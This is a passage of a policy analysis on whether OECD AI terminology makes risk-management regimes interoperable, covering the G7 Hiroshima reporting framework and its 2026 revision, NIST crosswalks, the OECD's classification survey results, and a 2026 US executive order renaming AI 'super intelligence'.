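The OECD published its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025, covering 20 organisations. In a later post, the OECD describes it as covering all 25 reports from that year, but five of them appeared after the analysis.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, large technology companies concentrated more on risks to society and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses often disclosed similar information in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but far fewer used watermarks or similar technical markers.

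Participants' answers in the OECD's reporting scheme were difficult to compare. The scheme defined advanced AI broadly enough to admit both frontier developers and small teams building regional language models. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) credit this flexibility with attracting a varied group but find that it also has a drawback. Their co-author Elham Tabassi had contributed to the classification framework while at NIST. Even within a scheme run by the OECD, companies were not sure that they meant the same things by the same terms, and participants asked the OECD for a shared glossary based on its definitions. They also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty.

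The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, partly in response to these complaints. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes as well as room for explanation. Respondents identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and each question is labelled with the groups that should answer it. The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence. The new questions cover limits on the tools an agent may use and ways for a human to interrupt it.

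The new format has made simple counts possible. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight, fewer than a third, described assessing an agent together with its tools, data, connected systems and surroundings, which is the kind of description the classification framework was designed for. Nobody verifies the answers, so these figures measure what organisations are willing to state in public, and their real practices could be better or worse.

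Participation has grown, though less than the pledges suggested. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports (25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026) from about 44 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of those named had a new report on the site by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management* now gives the date as 15 January 2027.

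French organisations filed ten of the 2026 reports after filing none in 2025, probably partly because of France's G7 presidency. None of the 60 reports is listed under the United Kingdom or Italy, although both are G7 members and the scheme was developed during Italy's presidency.

### Lifecycle without dimensions

Neither version of the questionnaire mentions the classification framework or its five dimensions. In version 2.0, the OECD suggests several other frameworks that a company might use to define and classify risks, including NIST's AI RMF, the OECD AI Principles and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

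This makes sense because the OECD said at the framework's launch that it was most relevant to "specific AI applications, rather than generic AI systems". A company such as OpenAI would struggle to give one answer about the users, sector or optionality of a model that thousands of other businesses build into their products. In addition, the G7 scheme covers how an organisation behaves, whereas an OECD profile describes one system in one setting.

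The questionnaire does take the lifecycle from earlier OECD work. Companies list the tools and practices they use at each of six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. These are essentially the six phases of the 2022 framework. Some of the other vocabulary comes from NIST, which based its own account of AI actors on OECD work. A question about the decision to deploy a system refers to TEVV, and a note on severe risks points respondents to the AI RMF.

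The scheme also overlaps with EU law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and its code of practice. The Centre found that 80% of the questions concern matters covered by the EU rules, and that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse some of it in a G7 report, but the OECD states in its disclaimer that filing a report does not establish compliance with any other framework.

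## Whether shared terms make regimes interoperable

Interoperability can be divided into three levels, and when a company reuses its EU evidence in a G7 report, its paperwork is interoperable at some levels but not all.

Shared terms allow an official in Ottawa to know what an official in Brussels means by "AI system". Matching procedures allow a company to reuse its test results, because the steps of the two frameworks are similar enough. Under legal acceptance, a regulator treats compliance with a foreign framework as compliance with its own, so a bank with complete documentation under the NIST framework would have little more to do in Europe.

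The OECD mostly supplies shared terms, hoping they will make procedures easier to match. The case for using its terms as the common vocabulary depends on the regimes being similar enough to match, people applying the terms in the same way, the terms fitting current AI systems, and governments continuing to use them.

### Matching the procedures

The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared existing frameworks for managing AI risk and found that, although some elements differ, all the frameworks follow a similar process, which is sometimes "functionally equivalent".

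The OECD set out the common steps in another paper of the same year, *Advancing Accountability in AI*. It has since used them in its due diligence guidance for responsible AI, which advises companies on finding and dealing with the harm their AI may cause. In the guidance's glossary, the OECD matches its terms with those of NIST and others.

| OECD common step | Term in OECD due diligence | NIST's AI RMF | What still differs |
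|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Identify | Map | Due diligence starts with the whole business, Map with an AI system |
| Assess | Assess | Measure | Due diligence includes the company's link to harm caused by its business partners |
| Treat | Cease, prevent, mitigate and remedy | Manage | In due diligence, the action depends on the company's part in causing the harm |
| Monitor and review | Track | Part of internal governance | Some frameworks, such as ISO 31000, make this a separate step |

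The steps match more closely than the ideas of risk behind them. NIST counts good consequences as well as bad ones. The EU's AI Act counts only harm, and defines risk by its likelihood and severity. The OECD's due diligence guidance covers harm to people, society and the environment that a company causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business relationships. Suppose a bank buys its credit-scoring model from a supplier that mistreats the workers who label its data. The bank would have to look into this under the OECD's guidance, but NIST's Map function does not clearly require it to.

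The OECD's "Treat" and NIST's "Manage" also correspond less closely than they appear to. The OECD calls the two sets of actions "generally consistent", but notes that NIST allows an organisation to transfer or accept a risk. A bank that insures itself against discrimination claims transfers its own risk but does not help the applicants it wrongly refuses. In its guidance, the OECD expects a company that has caused harm to help put it right.

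Several Asian bodies have worked out more detailed crosswalks with NIST. Singapore's AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems, has had a crosswalk with the AI RMF since October 2023, and Singapore added another in May 2025 for NIST's profile on generative AI. In December 2024 Korea's TTA, a technology standards body, matched the AI RMF with its guidebook for developing trustworthy AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST produced a crosswalk of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. This order makes sense because comparing two procedures requires knowing what their terms mean, though the second crosswalk suggests that matching the terms was not enough.

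*Crosswalk Documents*, the NIST page that lists these tables, states that NIST does not endorse the frameworks matched with its own and that a listing does not mean either text fully covers the other. Anyone may submit a crosswalk, and Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. NIST checks submissions against its listing rules, which require a crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately but have no similar requirement for the other framework.

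Crosswalks also need updating. In August 2025, a revised version replaced the January 2023 crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. NIST is now revising the AI RMF itself, which could make every crosswalk on the list out of date at once.

The crosswalks also weaken the OECD's claim to be the common source. Only one on the list, the two-page table from January 2023, covers an OECD text. Japan, Singapore and Korea matched their guidance with NIST's framework, so the OECD's work reaches them mostly through the definitions that NIST adapted from it.

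### Whether people apply the terms alike

In June 2021 the OECD tested a draft of its classification framework in an online survey. It asked people to classify one of seven systems, which included a credit-scoring system, a voice assistant and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The OECD received more than 850 responses, but only 151 people finished classifying one of these systems, and another 18 classified a system of their own choice. About four in five respondents did not finish, which is discouraging for a framework designed to be user-friendly.

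For each criterion, the OECD measured the share of respondents who gave the same answer and averaged it over the seven systems. Agreement was highest on whether personal data identified an individual (85%) and lowest on data quality (52%), while agreement on the system's autonomy was 56%. The OECD concluded that people were "significantly better" at applying the social and economic criteria consistently than the technical ones.

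These percentages are hard to compare because some questions had two possible answers and others had three. At least half of the respondents must agree when there are two answers, but the minimum is a third when there are three. Averaging the OECD's figures separately for the two types of question, and leaving out the one criterion with seven possible answers, changes the comparison.

| Dimensions | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
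|---|---|---|
| People and Planet, Economic Context | 75% | 67% |
| Data and Input, AI Model, Task and Output | 76% | 58% |

People agreed about as much on technical matters as on social ones when the questions were simple. They agreed less on technical matters only when they had to choose among three answers.

A lack of information probably explains much of this. The OECD found that classifying technical features takes more information than is usually available about a system. When it asked how the model had been built, 27% of the responses were blank or uncertain. Anyone who has applied for a loan can guess whether applicants can opt out of a credit score, but few people outside the bank know how it trained the model. Identifiability is a technical criterion, but people can often work it out from the system's purpose, because a bank needs to know whose credit score it is using.

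The result for autonomy is more worrying, because many rules, including Canada's directive, depend on the role of humans. When 26 people classified the credit-scoring system, agreement on its autonomy fell in the OECD's lowest band, meaning that no answer received more than half of the responses. The OECD's own experts rated its autonomy as low. Two regulators could both use the word "autonomy" and still put the same bank's software at different levels.

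In response to the survey, the OECD rephrased several questions and put curly brackets around criteria that had drawn inconsistent answers. But it left autonomy unbracketed, perhaps because a profile without it would be of little use. The survey had offered three answers on autonomy, while the published framework has four levels, and a finer scale usually makes agreement harder.

The survey's respondents were volunteers working from short descriptions, and a regulator with access to a company's documents should do better. But the OECD measured only whether respondents agreed, and they may have agreed on a wrong answer. The system with the fewest respondents, which finds icebergs in satellite images, was classified by only seven people, so its figures mean little. Overall, the second assumption holds for yes-or-no facts and is doubtful for matters of degree.

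### General-purpose models

When the OECD published its framework, nine months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, it had already tried to classify GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could be built into products in almost any sector, so the OECD's experts had to pick a use before they could classify it, and they chose creative writing.

The resulting profile describes a fairly harmless product. Its users are amateurs who can opt out, its deployment is narrow, its autonomy is low, and a breakdown would not affect essential services. The OECD points out that an application giving medical advice would need different treatment, even if it used the same model. Most of the answers under People and Planet and under Economic Context would change, while those under AI Model would stay nearly the same.

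Even with a use chosen, the experts seem to have gone back to describing the model in general. They gave the business function as "Any" and listed free elections among the things the system might affect. Those answers fit GPT-3 itself much better than a story-writing tool.

A defender of the framework can reply that models affect people only through products, and that every product has users, a sector and a purpose that someone can record. The OECD similarly concluded from the survey that the framework is best suited to specific applications. This reply works well for a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications, because an official can classify the bank's tool and needs to know about the underlying model only where it affects the classification.

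The reply works less well for general assistants, which are now among the most widely used AI products. One person may ask an assistant for a poem and, a minute later, for advice about a rash. The assistant is "in the field" in the OECD's sense, but it has no single purpose or sector.

The OECD's survey suggests that deploying a system is not enough to make people classify it consistently. For each system, the OECD reported how far respondents agreed on 24 criteria. Among three products already in use, agreement reached the highest band on 14 criteria for credit scoring, 7 for the voice assistant and 4 for an online shop's recommendation engine. The OECD observed that the more general the system was, the less respondents agreed.

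Splitting the work might help. A developer could answer the questions about data and the model once, and each business that builds on the model could add its own answers about users, sector and autonomy. The G7 questionnaire now divides its questions between developers and deployers in a similar way. The OECD's terms would still apply, but no single profile would describe the whole system, so a regulator would depend on two companies describing it consistently.

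### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the US law firm Wiley Rein, this applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms.

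Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week earlier. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The United States helped write the OECD's vocabulary and has endorsed the Recommendation that contains it, but the government still dropped the most basic term.

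NIST soon followed. Wiley Rein quotes a statement on NIST's website that the agency "is working to update its communications" to include the new term, and NIST has renamed its topic page on AI. The AI RMF keeps its name for now because it is an existing document, but the revised version will be a new one, so NIST will presumably have to use "SI" in it.

The order uses "super intelligence" for whatever US law already defines as AI, so the meaning has so far changed much less than the name. The legal definition, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, is almost word for word the OECD's 2019 definition, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". The OECD replaced that version in 2023. NIST had also removed "human-defined" from the definition in the AI RMF, so American officials were already working with two definitions of AI before the order introduced a second name.

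The lawyer Jennifer Dickey sees the practical problem for companies as managing two vocabularies. In *AI by any other name?*, she writes that the two may refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. Wiley Rein likewise warns of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes.

If only the name changes, a single row in a crosswalk can record it. But this name makes misreading more likely. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds, but under the order it also covers a bank's credit-scoring software. A European official who came across federal guidance on "SI risk" could easily assume it had nothing to do with banks.

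A new definition would be a much bigger change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation defining "super intelligence", including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No draft appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether he met the deadline. If Congress limited the term to the most capable models, for example, the term in American law would differ from the OECD's in both name and scope. So far, the fourth assumption has failed only for the word and still holds for the definition.

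### The same terms with different duties

Even if all four assumptions held, the savings for companies would be uncertain. The OECD plausibly predicts that interoperability would "reduce enforcement and compliance costs". Measuring the saving would require comparing how long companies take to complete a second framework with and without a crosswalk. The French comparison of the G7 questionnaire with EU rules counted matching questions rather than hours. The matching questions may also be the quickest to answer. A company can copy a description of its model from one form to another in minutes, whereas a new test for bias could take weeks.

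Legal acceptance is further off, and better vocabulary would do little to bring it closer. Suppose the bank's American and European lawyers agree on the meaning of every term, from "AI system" to "risk". Under the AI RMF, the bank may find that its training data underrepresent some applicants, record this and decide to tolerate the risk. NIST has no power to object, although lending law might forbid it. Under the AI Act, the same system is high-risk, and its data must meet legal requirements regardless of how much risk the bank will tolerate. The American file therefore doesn't satisfy the European regulator, even though the lawyers on both sides understand it.

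Only governments can make the regimes interoperable, by agreeing to accept each other's assessments, and the United States does not seem inclined to. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid creating international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Wiley Rein. The EU also has reason to be cautious, because companies that follow the AI RMF decide for themselves which risks to accept, and the EU made its requirements binding to prevent that.
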